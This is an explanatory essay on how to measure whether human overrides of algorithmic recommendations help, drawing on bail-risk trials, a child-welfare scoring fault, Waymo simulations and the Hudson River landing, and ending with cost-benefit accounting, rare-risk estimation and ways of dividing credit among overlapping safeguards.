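The most direct way to find out what a recommendation does is to show it in some randomly chosen cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results of such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

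A court clerk numbered the cases in sequence, and the judge received the score and the recommendation for the even-numbered ones. The table combines counts from the first analysis with counts from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which uses a slightly updated version of the same data. "Released" means only that the judge asked for no cash. Some defendants stayed in jail for other reasons.

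| Result | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Judge released, score recommended bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge set bail, score recommended release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Released, new criminal activity | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released, no new criminal activity | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |

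When the judge saw the score, she departed from its recommendation in 24.5 percent of cases. When she did not see it, her decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases, so most of the disagreement came from her making up her own mind rather than from distrust of the algorithm. Showing her the score reduced the disagreement by less than a fifth.

Random assignment also gets around part of the selective-labels problem. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, the two groups should contain about the same share of harmless people, meaning those who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge released more harmless people when she saw the score, she must have demanded bail from correspondingly fewer, even though nobody can tell which of the people given bail were harmless. In the table, the share of people who were harmless and released rose by 0.7 percentage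 points, so the share needlessly given bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who were released and offended fell by 1.1 points. Mistakes therefore fell by about 1.7 points in total, which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a more refined method, found no significant improvement.

The trial assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant that the computer had rated him dangerous and this changed how he behaved. Judges could also have learned from the scores they saw and applied the lesson to cases without one, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

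The 2020 analysis also found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. The later analysis found no significant improvement for either sex, or for white or non-white defendants. Both used interim data covering about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

Even a perfect trial of this kind tests whether showing a recommendation helps, not whether overriding it helps. No group of defendants in Dane County had their bail set by the score alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the score recommended bail and cases where it recommended release, and found no sign that seeing the score made the judge better at choosing when to override it.

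### When the judge is harsher than the score

A second trial, reported in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. When the Dane County judge and the score differed, the judge was usually more lenient, but the Utah judges were much harsher than the score. Without seeing the score, they set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7 percent of all cases. Of the people the score recommended releasing, judges released about 20 percent when they did not see it and 28 percent when they did.

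In the group without scores, 14.0 percent of the people who received bail against the recommendation were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years, compared with 9.8 percent of those judges released in line with it. The judges may have noticed danger that the score did not reflect. But bail can also lead someone to lose a job or a home, and so might have caused some of the later crime.

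The Utah researchers sorted defendants by what would happen under each decision. The last column of the table adds what each group would mean for a judge who overrides a "release" score by setting bail.

| Type of defendant | If released | If given cash bail | Effect of the override on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest | None |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest | Harmful |
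| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest | Rescue |
| "Hopeless" | New arrest | New arrest | None |

Ordinary risk scores predict only the second column, so a high score cannot show whether bail would prevent the crime. Nobody can place a particular defendant in the table either, because each person receives only one of the two decisions.

To get estimates anyway, the researchers assumed that they had recorded everything relevant to the outcome that the judges knew. This is unusually plausible in Utah, where judges made the first decision from a file, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the charges, the criminal histories and the arresting officers' written statements, which they analysed with a language model. Still, a judge in a small county might recognise a defendant's name from years earlier, and the files would not show it.

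The trial did not produce a single answer to whether showing judges the score improved their decisions. When the researchers counted cash bail as a harm in itself, showing the score usually looked better, because judges who saw it set bail less often. With other weights, the result was unclear or reversed. We can use the trial to estimate how the judges' decisions changed, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a needless night in jail against a crime.

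### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Where nobody has run a randomized trial, courts sometimes provide something similar. Many assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others.

Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and police later arrest 18 of them. The strict judge releases 70, and police later arrest 10. The lenient judge's 20 extra releases led to eight extra arrests, so about 40 percent of the defendants whom only the strict judge would jail would be arrested if released. A score that put their risk at 15 percent would be too low, and the strict judge would have some reason to override it.

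This works only if the strict judge would also jail everyone whom the lenient judge would jail. Suppose instead that she would release five of those people and jail 25 whom he would release. The difference is still 20 releases and eight arrests, but it now comes from comparing two separate groups, and 40 percent may not be the arrest rate of either. The method also gives no estimate for people whom every judge would jail.

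In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges. In their simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. Judges could still share a ranking based on something else, such as the current charge, but this finding makes that less plausible.

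A later analysis of the same data gave weaker support for replacing judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Handing an algorithm only the decisions where such mistakes occurred improved results, but handing it all decisions could be better or worse, depending on how policymakers weighed jail against crime.

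In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2025, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked which judges beat an algorithm when they override it. In the working paper, about 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

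The researchers then looked at what the better judges did differently. They collected details from the case files that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. These details helped a model predict the better judges' decisions but not the others'. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which do not predict misconduct particularly well.

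This is the most useful result here for anyone designing a system with an override, because it suggests the value of overriding depends on who does it and what they notice. But the study covers only 62 judges, so 10 percent is about six people. Even if all 62 were equally good, a few would look better by luck. The extra case details support the view that the difference is real, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this evidence suggestive.

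### Bounds instead of estimates

A researcher who distrusts these assumptions can calculate the lowest and highest answers that the missing outcomes could produce. This range, called a **bound**, must contain the true answer.

The Dane County figures show how it works. Without seeing the score, the judge set bail for 89 people whom the score recommended releasing. If all 89 would have offended after release, the score would have made 89 mistakes that the judge avoided. If none would have, the judge made 89 mistakes that the score would have avoided. D’Amour gives the general formula for comparing a person with an algorithm:

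width of the range = (1 + ℓ) × Pr(the person sets bail and the algorithm recommends release),

where ℓ is the cost of a needless bail decision divided by the cost of a wrong release. If the two mistakes cost the same, ℓ is 1 and the range is 2 × 9.4 percent, or about 19 percentage points wide.

A wide range can still show whether the score would have demanded bail needlessly more often than the judge did. The judge released 195 people whom the score would have given bail. If more than 89 of them stayed out of trouble, the score would have demanded needless bail more often than she did, even if all 89 people in the unknown group were harmless. It seems likely that more than 89 did, because about 70 percent of everyone she released stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both halves of the trial and using other facts about each case. They found that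 the score alone would have demanded unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge. Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, was also harsher than the judge when they gave it the same facts.

For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge over the score alone if a needless bail decision was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the evidence did not favour the score alone at any value between 0.01 and 100.

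When people and machines disagree often, the bounds become too wide to be useful. In Utah, judges set bail despite a recommendation to release in 52.7 percent of cases, so the same formula gives a range 105 points wide. A useful estimate would require a stronger assumption.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this approach to choosing between algorithms. An algorithm is on their "frontier" if no alternative is more accurate for either of two groups, or fairer between them, without being worse in another of these respects. Their method checks whether an algorithm already in use could be on the frontier under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, the method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

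An invented example, leaving fairness aside, shows how this is possible. Suppose judges released 70 of 100 defendants with identical records, and police arrested 60 of the 70. Even if none of the other 30 would have been arrested after release, 60 percent of the whole group would have been. An algorithm that predicts no arrest is wrong at least 60 times in 100, while one that predicts arrest is wrong at most 40 times. If police had arrested only 30 of the 70, the share of the whole group could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent, and either prediction could be better.

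Liu and colleagues can replace the range with an exact answer if the outcomes are missing at random, meaning that people with and without known outcomes do not differ once we account for their recorded traits. This assumption fails when a judge acts on something outside the file. Their work is theoretical so far, though they are preparing applications to real data. It evaluates rules that use recorded information, so it could show that people are overriding a bad rule, but not whether they override it in the right cases.

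### A fault that nobody planned

Occasionally a system fault works like an experiment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk to the child. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes what followed.

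Researchers could later compare the score on the worker's screen with the score that the system should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have treated a call that correctly displayed a 15 the same as one that displayed a 15 but should have displayed a 5.

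The comparison assumes that the fault was unrelated to anything else that made a call worrying. It also uses the corrected score as the right answer, although that score is still only a prediction and can be wrong about a particular family. The study shows that workers noticed when the machine's score differed from the one it was meant to produce, but it does not show whether any child was safer. The test was also fairly easy, because workers could look up much of the same information themselves. They might not catch a subtle flaw in the model's design as readily as a wrong input.

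In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues examined more ordinary use of the score in the same county, analysing four years of decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the rates at which it investigated calls about Black and white children would have been 20 percent, compared with 9 percent under the workers' decisions. This is good evidence that the workers' overrides changed who came under investigation, though a smaller gap does not by itself show that they chose the right families.

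### Replaying the event

Engineers can sometimes simulate what a machine would have done without the override. Waymo can do this after a safety driver takes over from one of its automated cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona and lists 47 collisions and minor contacts. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

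By this estimate, the drivers prevented one collision or contact about every 210,000 miles. The estimate comes much closer to counting rescues than California's takeover reports did, because it excludes takeovers that made no difference. Waymo did not expect any of the 47 events to cause severe injuries, so the rescues were also modest.

The simulation's accuracy depends on how well it models other road users. Waymo can run its own software exactly, but it has to guess how another driver would have braked or whether a cyclist would have swerved. The company also had an interest in the result. It has since run a more direct test by removing the driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had fewer injury crashes. This is better evidence on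 whether the cars need a human driver, but it cannot show what any particular takeover achieved.

Replaying human decisions is harder. On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus hit a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Investigators had to consider what would have happened if he had tried for a runway instead. Overrides raise the same question, although he had not overridden a machine or a rule.

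The National Transportation Safety Board had pilots fly the alternative in a simulator. When they turned back immediately after the bird strike, they reached a LaGuardia runway in seven of 13 attempts and Teterboro, another nearby airport, in one of two. Taken alone, these results might suggest that Sullenberger had an even chance of saving the plane as well as the passengers.

But the simulator pilots knew in advance what had happened and what they were going to do. The real crew had to recognise the bird strike, try to restore power and choose where to go. When investigators added a 35-second delay to one more simulated attempt to return to LaGuardia, the plane crashed. The board concluded in its 2010 report that landing on the river had given the best chance of survival.

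One delayed attempt is weak evidence, and a different delay might have given a different result. But the delayed run is the relevant one for judging Sullenberger's decision, because it tested whether a crew that needed time to think could have reached a runway. The runs without a delay tested only whether the plane could physically have done so. Leaving out the delay builds hindsight into the simulation. Trying for a runway was also riskier than its success rate suggests, because a plane that fell just short would have come down in a crowded city.

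### Why these methods cannot settle 1983

All of these methods estimate the missing outcome from other evidence. The trials use people whom chance placed in the other group, and the comparison of judges uses people who happened to get a more lenient judge. The study of the hotline fault relies on many calls with correct scores. Simulation requires a machine or an aircraft whose behaviour engineers understand well enough to reproduce.

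None of these sources exists for Petrov's decision. No group of Soviet duty officers saw the same alarm that night and split over whether to confirm it. Officers did face other false alarms, but with different warnings and in calmer years. Engineers might be able to replay the satellite software and test whether sunlight would set it off again, but that would explain only the alarm, and the uncertainty is about what the General Staff and Andropov would have done next. Officers in a war game know it is a game, and retired generals in a simulator know there was no attack, so neither group would face the same decision. Bounding the probability that the alarm would have led to war would not help either, because with no comparable cases it could be anywhere from zero to one. The only remaining approach is to judge each step in the chain between Petrov's report and a launch.

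Recurring overrides are different, because people override the system in some cases and follow it in similar ones. The studies of judges and hotline workers suggest that overrides tend to help when people have relevant information that the system lacks, such as an aggravating fact in a case file or the correct version of a wrong input. They are less likely to help when people react to a striking detail that predicts little. General claims about people and machines are also risky, since in the two bail trials the same score was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah.

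Even with thousands of cases, a trial usually estimates only the net effect of good and bad overrides. Suppose a company took the invented operator from the first section and randomly disabled her override button for half of a larger set of decisions. It would see that her overrides caused 20 extra bad outcomes per 10,000 decisions, but it could not tell whether this came from 50 harmful overrides and 30 rescues or from 20 harmful overrides and no rescues.

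The company might not notice the difference. With 10,000 decisions in each half, chance alone often produces a gap of 20. The company would need about 54,000 decisions in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A hospital network could collect that many drug alerts, but no country will ever have that many missile warnings.

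## What a fair account of benefits and costs would contain

Randomly disabling the hypothetical operator's override button would show that her overrides cause 20 extra bad outcomes in every 10,000 decisions. It would not show how much each outcome mattered or how much of a burden the overriding itself was. A fair account needs both, along with some rules that the people keeping it set before they know any outcomes.

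### Setting up the account

Whoever keeps the record should decide in advance what counts as one case. Suppose a doctor overrides 29 drug alerts. Twenty are the same needless warning about one patient, which she rightly dismisses every day. The other nine concern nine different patients, and she is wrong about six of them. She is right about 79 percent of the alerts but only 40 percent of the patients. Either unit is defensible, but someone who chooses it after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

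The account should include every override, to avoid the uneven recording found in newspapers and inquiries, and a random sample of acceptances, because these contain the missed overrides. The sample has to be large. The operator accepted 9,800 decisions and should have overruled 100 of them, so a sample of 300 would contain about three missed overrides on average, and about one sample in 20 would contain none.

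Someone has to examine the sampled acceptances afresh, because people often accept a recommendation without judging it. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, imagine three clinicians whose computer recommends the same drug for heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A second clinician also accepts, but she accepts 95 percent of all recommendations. The third, a nurse practitioner, believes the evidence for the drug but has never started a patient on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A simple count gives two votes for the recommendation and one against, although only the experienced doctor's response expressed a considered opinion of it.

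The reason for each override therefore belongs in the account. Singh and colleagues distinguish five kinds:

- the clinician knows something that the system does not;
- the clinician has the same information and disagrees;
- the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools;
- a local protocol takes precedence;
- the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Only some reasons for overriding a recommendation suggest that it was wrong. If 35 of 50 doctors declined a recommended heart drug because they were unsure how to manage it, a system that learned from their overrides might stop recommending a good treatment. Singh and colleagues expect to infer the reasons from patterns of behaviour, since clinicians do not record them in these terms, but they have not yet published a test of the method. It would help if clinicians wrote down their reasons at the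 time, before knowing the outcome biases their explanation, although few will write that they did not trust their own skill.

Reviewers then estimate how much each override changed the chance of an outcome and multiply that change by the size of the harm or benefit. An override that cut the chance of an injury from 30 to 10 percent counts as preventing a fifth of an injury, and one that raised the chance by the same amount counts as causing a fifth of an injury.

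The last entry is the running cost of the control, which includes staff time, delay and slips, such as an operator stopping a machine by accident. A slip is not an override, because nobody decided to overrule the machine, but it could not happen without the control. Harmful overrides are already in the account, so including them here would count them twice.

### The operator's balance

Suppose that each rescue gains one point, each harmful override loses one, and every override, whatever its result, also loses 0.05 points for time and delay.

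| Entry | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues | 30 | +1 | +30 |
| Harmful overrides | 50 | −1 | −50 |
| Overrides without effect | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Time and delay, all overrides | 200 | −0.05 | −10 |
| Balance | | | −30 |

The overrides without effect account for six of the ten points of running cost. The table leaves out the attention the operator spends watching the machine. If that came to only 0.001 points for each of the 10,000 decisions, the balance would fall to −40.

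On the table's figures, the account would break even if each rescue were worth two points.

Now suppose that one of the 120 overrides without effect was the dismissal of a warning that, if someone had acted on it, could have led to a disaster costing 10,000 points. No disaster happened, and reviewers cannot tell whether one would have. If *p* is the probability that the override averted it, then

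balance = −30 + 10,000 × *p*.

The account breaks even when *p* is 0.3 percent. At 0.1 percent the balance is −20, and at 1 percent it is +70. The illustrative estimates of Petrov's causal contribution in the second section ranged from 0.005 to 4 percent, which would put the balance between −29.5 and +370. Even if the reviewers spent years examining the other 199 overrides, the verdict could still depend on *p*.

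A rough estimate of *p* would sometimes be enough. Hellman argues that even an estimate of nuclear risk that could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 would be useful, because the plausible values range so widely. Reviewers who all put *p* between 1 and 10 percent would not need to agree on a figure, since the benefits of the power to override exceed its costs throughout that range. Their disagreement would affect the conclusion only if their estimates fell on both sides of 0.3 percent.

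### Whether one great rescue is enough

People who cite Petrov to defend human override often assume that one great rescue justifies many small losses. If *p* really is 1 percent, they are right about the operator, who is worth having despite her 50 harmful overrides.

The objection is that a large enough disaster can make almost any probability sufficient. If the disaster would mean a loss of a million points, the account breaks even at a probability of 0.003 percent. For a loss of a billion points, it breaks even at three chances in 100 million, which nobody can distinguish from zero.

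Pascal's mugging is an extreme version of this problem. In Nick Bostrom's story, a stranger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal hands it over because a tiny chance of so much happiness seems worth more than the wallet. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

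It is hard to find a principled place to stop. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A **reckless** theory recommends giving up any gain, however great, for a tiny chance of something enormous. A **timid** theory recommends passing up any gain, however great, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A **non-transitive** theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

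An override with a 99 percent chance of preventing a loss of a million points seems better than one that is certain to prevent a loss of 10,000. Further swaps seem just as reasonable if each one multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the loss by 100, but after 1,000 swaps the chance of preventing any loss is about 0.004 percent. Someone who accepts every swap must prefer that small chance to the certain rescue or give up transitivity, while someone who refuses a swap gives up a benefit 100 times as large for a slightly higher chance of success.

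The paradox is a reason for caution at very long odds, but it does not apply to the operator's case, where a 0.3 percent chance is about one in 333. The EA Forum's page *Pascal’s mugging* notes that the label requires very small probabilities as well as high stakes, and that people sometimes wrongly apply it to high stakes alone. Someone who thinks *p* is 1 percent should let the rescue outweigh the small losses, while someone who thinks it is 0.01 percent should not, though both can reason in the same way and disagree only about the facts.

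### Counting only what can be counted

A critic may reply that almost any safeguard can be defended by imagining a disaster it would prevent, so only cases that someone can count should carry weight. The security specialist Bruce Schneier makes part of this argument in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), where he complains that people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He calls such thinking "only half of the cost-benefit equation".

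Schneier objects to treating a remote possibility as a certainty, and the account avoids this by multiplying the loss by *p*. Leaving the possibility out is a different mistake, because it sets *p* to zero. Concorde was as risky the day before its July 2000 crash as on the day itself, but nobody had yet died in a Concorde crash, so a count of deaths would have made it look like the safest airliner in the world. Hellman cites a newspaper's observation that the one crash made it statistically the most dangerous, because it had made so few flights.

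The critic has a point about stories that come with no evidence. A fair account would include a possible disaster only if its advocate lists the steps that would have led to it and gives a probability range for each. Burst tyres and punctured fuel tanks could be counted long before the Concorde crashed. Some of the steps towards a nuclear war can also be counted, but the ranges for the others will be wide.

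The advocate should also have to consider the disasters that an override could cause.

### Disasters on both sides

An operator who can avert a disaster by overruling a machine can usually cause one in the same way. If *q* is the probability that one of her overrides caused a loss of 10,000 points, then

balance = −30 + 10,000 × (*p* − *q*).

The account now breaks even only if *p* exceeds *q* by 0.3 percentage points. With *p* at 0.5 percent and *q* at 0.3 percent, the balance is −10, whereas counting the rescue alone would have made it +20. If *p* and *q* are equal, the possible disasters cancel out and the balance depends only on the ordinary cases.

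The chance that a person overrides a faulty system and the chance that they override a correct one often depend on the same habit. An officer who distrusts computers is more likely to dismiss a false missile warning and also more likely to dismiss a real one. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency pumps when the reactor needed the water, but their power to do so might have been valuable if the pumps had been flooding the reactor for no reason.

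Military discretion similarly has both benefits and risks. Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* reports that the Soviet Union had 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and that the local commander could have launched them without further codes or commands from Moscow. A commander with that much freedom could have refused a reckless order or started a nuclear war without any order. Hellman explains that governments give such freedom to people far down the chain of command because an enemy who killed the leaders would otherwise escape retaliation.

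Reviewers are likely to underestimate *q* if they work from famous cases, which are mostly rescues. For every great rescue they count, they should therefore ask when the same disposition to override would have been catastrophic, and estimate the probability of that situation by the same method and just as generously. This comparison could also favour override, because a critic who warns that an operator might shut down a vital safeguard must also consider the chance that the safeguard itself will malfunction.

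### Override as insurance

Some defenders of override accept that the operator's record is poor but argue that it is the wrong evidence, because she is there for an event that has not happened yet. They compare her to fire insurance, which a homeowner buys without expecting a fire, and treat the 30 points she loses as the premium.

The argument can be correct. Suppose that a disaster threatens a loss of 10,000 points once in a million decisions, and that the operator always prevents it. She then prevents an average loss of 100 points in every 10,000 decisions, so the power to override is worth 70 points after the 30-point premium. But if 100 companies each employed such an operator for 10,000 decisions, about 99 would face no threatened disaster. Even with perfect accounts, those companies would record a balance of −30 and might reasonably doubt that she was worth employing.

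Rare dangers also come in clusters, which makes quiet periods even less informative. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10 percent of the total risk of nuclear war in the 66 years from 1955, though it was only 0.13 percent of that time. Even a careful record of almost any other month would have missed that risk.

A useless safeguard has the same record as a valuable one that has not yet been needed, so defenders of the insurance argument need to test the policy in some other way. They can pool the records of many operators, look for the early steps of a disaster, or run simulations to see whether operators act when they should.

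A simulation could easily change the result. In the experiment with automated checklists, only 25 percent of pilots resisted the advice to shut down the wrong engine. If the operator caught only a quarter of threatened disasters, her average gain would fall from 100 points to 25, and the power to override would bring a net loss of five points after the premium.

Override also differs from fire insurance because an operator, unlike an insurance policy, can cause a disaster. Any chance of this reduces the value of being able to override, and a large enough chance makes it worthless.

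An organisation that mainly wants protection against disasters may be able to get it with smaller losses. Most of the operator's losses come from everyday decisions, so the organisation could allow her to override only when the stakes are very high. She would miss 30 ordinary rescues, but avoid 50 ordinary harmful overrides and save time. But she would also get less practice, and might hesitate or misjudge when a serious case came.

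### How many cases reveal a rare failure

Suppose that none of the operator's 200 overrides caused a disaster. Surgeons face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the **rule of three**. If something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. For 200 overrides, that is about 1.5 percent.

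The rule estimates the highest risk that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean record. If each case carries a risk *r*, the probability that nothing goes wrong in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *r* gives roughly 3/*n*. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typing errors in 200 pages and can estimate that fewer than 1.5 percent of pages have one. The operator's 200 overrides support the same limit. But a 1.5 percent risk of losing 10,000 points would be an average loss of 150 points per override, so her clean record provides very little reassurance.

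Inverting the rule gives the number of cases needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The last column of the table assumes that the operator overrides the system 200 times a year.

| Risk of disaster per override | Overrides needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 percent | 1,000 | 5 |
| 0.01 percent | 30,000 | 150 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 15,000 |

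The same calculation applies to nuclear deterrence. After 66 years without a nuclear war, the upper limit on the probability of one is about 4.5 percent a year. Hellman's estimate of 1 percent a year is well below that limit, and the calculation would not exclude it until 300 years had passed without a nuclear war.

Seeing one failure is also much easier than finding out whether override makes failures rarer. Suppose disasters follow 0.1 percent of decisions without an operator and 0.05 percent with one. A trial would need about 47,000 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and ten times as many if both rates were ten times lower.

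People who want to be cautious sometimes use the upper limit as if it were the actual risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this can backfire and advise that it is "better to be candid than conservative". In the operator's account, a 1.5 percent risk on each of 200 overrides would add an expected loss of 30,000 points, which no plausible number of rescues could make up for. The limit is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, and the true risk is probably much lower. A better estimate would use other evidence, such as how similar operators have done, and carry the remaining uncertainty through the calculation.

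The error grows when people combine several limits, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains. Suppose an operator makes ten kinds of override and has done each 200 times without a disaster. Adding the ten limits gives a limit of 15 percent on the risk of a disaster in one round of all ten. But she has completed 200 such rounds without a disaster, so the limit for a round is 1.5 percent.

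### Credit when safeguards overlap

In many cases somebody else would have caught the error. Suppose four checks stand between a false alarm and a launch, and any one of them would have been enough to prevent the launch. There are several ways to divide the credit among them.

Under the **but-for test**, a check gets credit only if the disaster would have happened without it. Here, removing any one of the four checks would not have led to disaster, so none gets credit. Sempere (2019) makes the same point with calculus in *Shapley values*, an essay for people who compare charitable projects. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so by this test neither made a difference. The test can also assign too much credit in total. If all four checks had been necessary, each would get credit for the entire rescue.

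The but-for test correctly shows whether an organisation could safely remove one check. But if each of four checks adds nothing while the other three are in place, it doesn't follow that the organisation could safely remove all four. Once three are gone, the fourth provides all the remaining protection, so the organisation has to recalculate after each removal.

The **Shapley value**, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, imagines adding the checks one at a time and gives each the average of what it adds over every possible order. In symbols, the share of check *i* among *n* checks is

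Σ over *S* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is any group of the other checks, |*S*| is the number of checks in it, and *v* is the value that a group achieves. When any one check is enough, a check adds something only if it comes first, when *S* is empty. Each is first in 6 of the 24 possible orders and gets a quarter. The shares always add up to the total.

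Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a person's or part's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person or part. If three other checks would have to fail before the outcome depended on a given check, that check's degree of responsibility is 1/4.

The two rules agree about the four checks but not in general. The table gives the credit that each check or voter receives.

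| Situation | But-for test | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of four checks is enough | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All four checks are necessary | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| A candidate wins a vote 11–0 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. The eleven degrees add up to almost two, so they cannot be used to divide a prize. They measure how close each vote came to being decisive. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

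A low degree of responsibility can be a good sign. Chockler and Halpern point out that if each of three parts has a degree of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two. An organisation should therefore prefer a rescuer who shares responsibility with several working checks to one who bears all of it.

The measure is less reliable when one check acts before the others. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a simple model, her degree of responsibility is 1/2, because Billy's throw would also have broken the bottle. In a model that records whose rock hit the bottle, it can be 1, because Billy's rock did not hit it. Petrov's report came before his superiors had reached a decision, so his degree of responsibility could be 1/4 or 1 depending on the model, even if everyone agreed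 about the facts.

The Shapley value depends on what counts as one participant. In one of Sempere's invented examples, a charity's reminders help a government vaccinate more people. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten organisations. Similarly, suppose one of the four checks is a general staff of three officers, any of whom would have stopped the alarm. Counting the officers separately reduces Petrov's share from a quarter to a sixth.

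The Shapley value can also reward the wrong decision. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, study someone who can reach a result in several ways, some of which rely on other people's work. An operator faces a similar choice if she can either leave an automatic pump running, which would save the whole reactor, or take over and save a tenth of it. She gets credit for a tenth of the reactor if she takes over, but none if she leaves the pump running, because the pump then did all the work. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this can happen under any rule that shares out exactly the value achieved, gives nothing to those who could never have contributed, and gives no extra credit for overlapping contributions.

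They also describe a rule that avoids the problem by dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed in any of the possible ways. The operator would then get half of whatever the two of them achieved, so she would leave the pump running. The drawback is that people can receive credit for work that nobody used. That may be acceptable, since few organisations reward anyone for leaving a machine alone.

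Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what she knew beforehand. Suppose an officer thinks it equally likely that zero, one, two or three other people would catch a false alarm. Her expected responsibility for stopping it is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, or about 52 percent, even if three others were in fact ready to catch it. This is a fairer basis for judging the officer herself, because she could not have known how many others would act.

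None of these shares should replace causal contribution in the account. Suppose 10,000 points are at stake, and a fourth check that never fails is added to the three from the section on near misses, which each fail one time in ten. If the three fail independently, the fourth prevents an average loss of 10 points per alarm. If a shared fault also defeats all three at once in 5 percent of alarms, the fourth prevents an average loss of about 510 points, but its Shapley value rises only from about 2,800 to about 3,100. Someone could use the Shapley value to divide a reward, but to decide whether the fourth check is worth 100 points per alarm, they need to know whether the other three would fail together.
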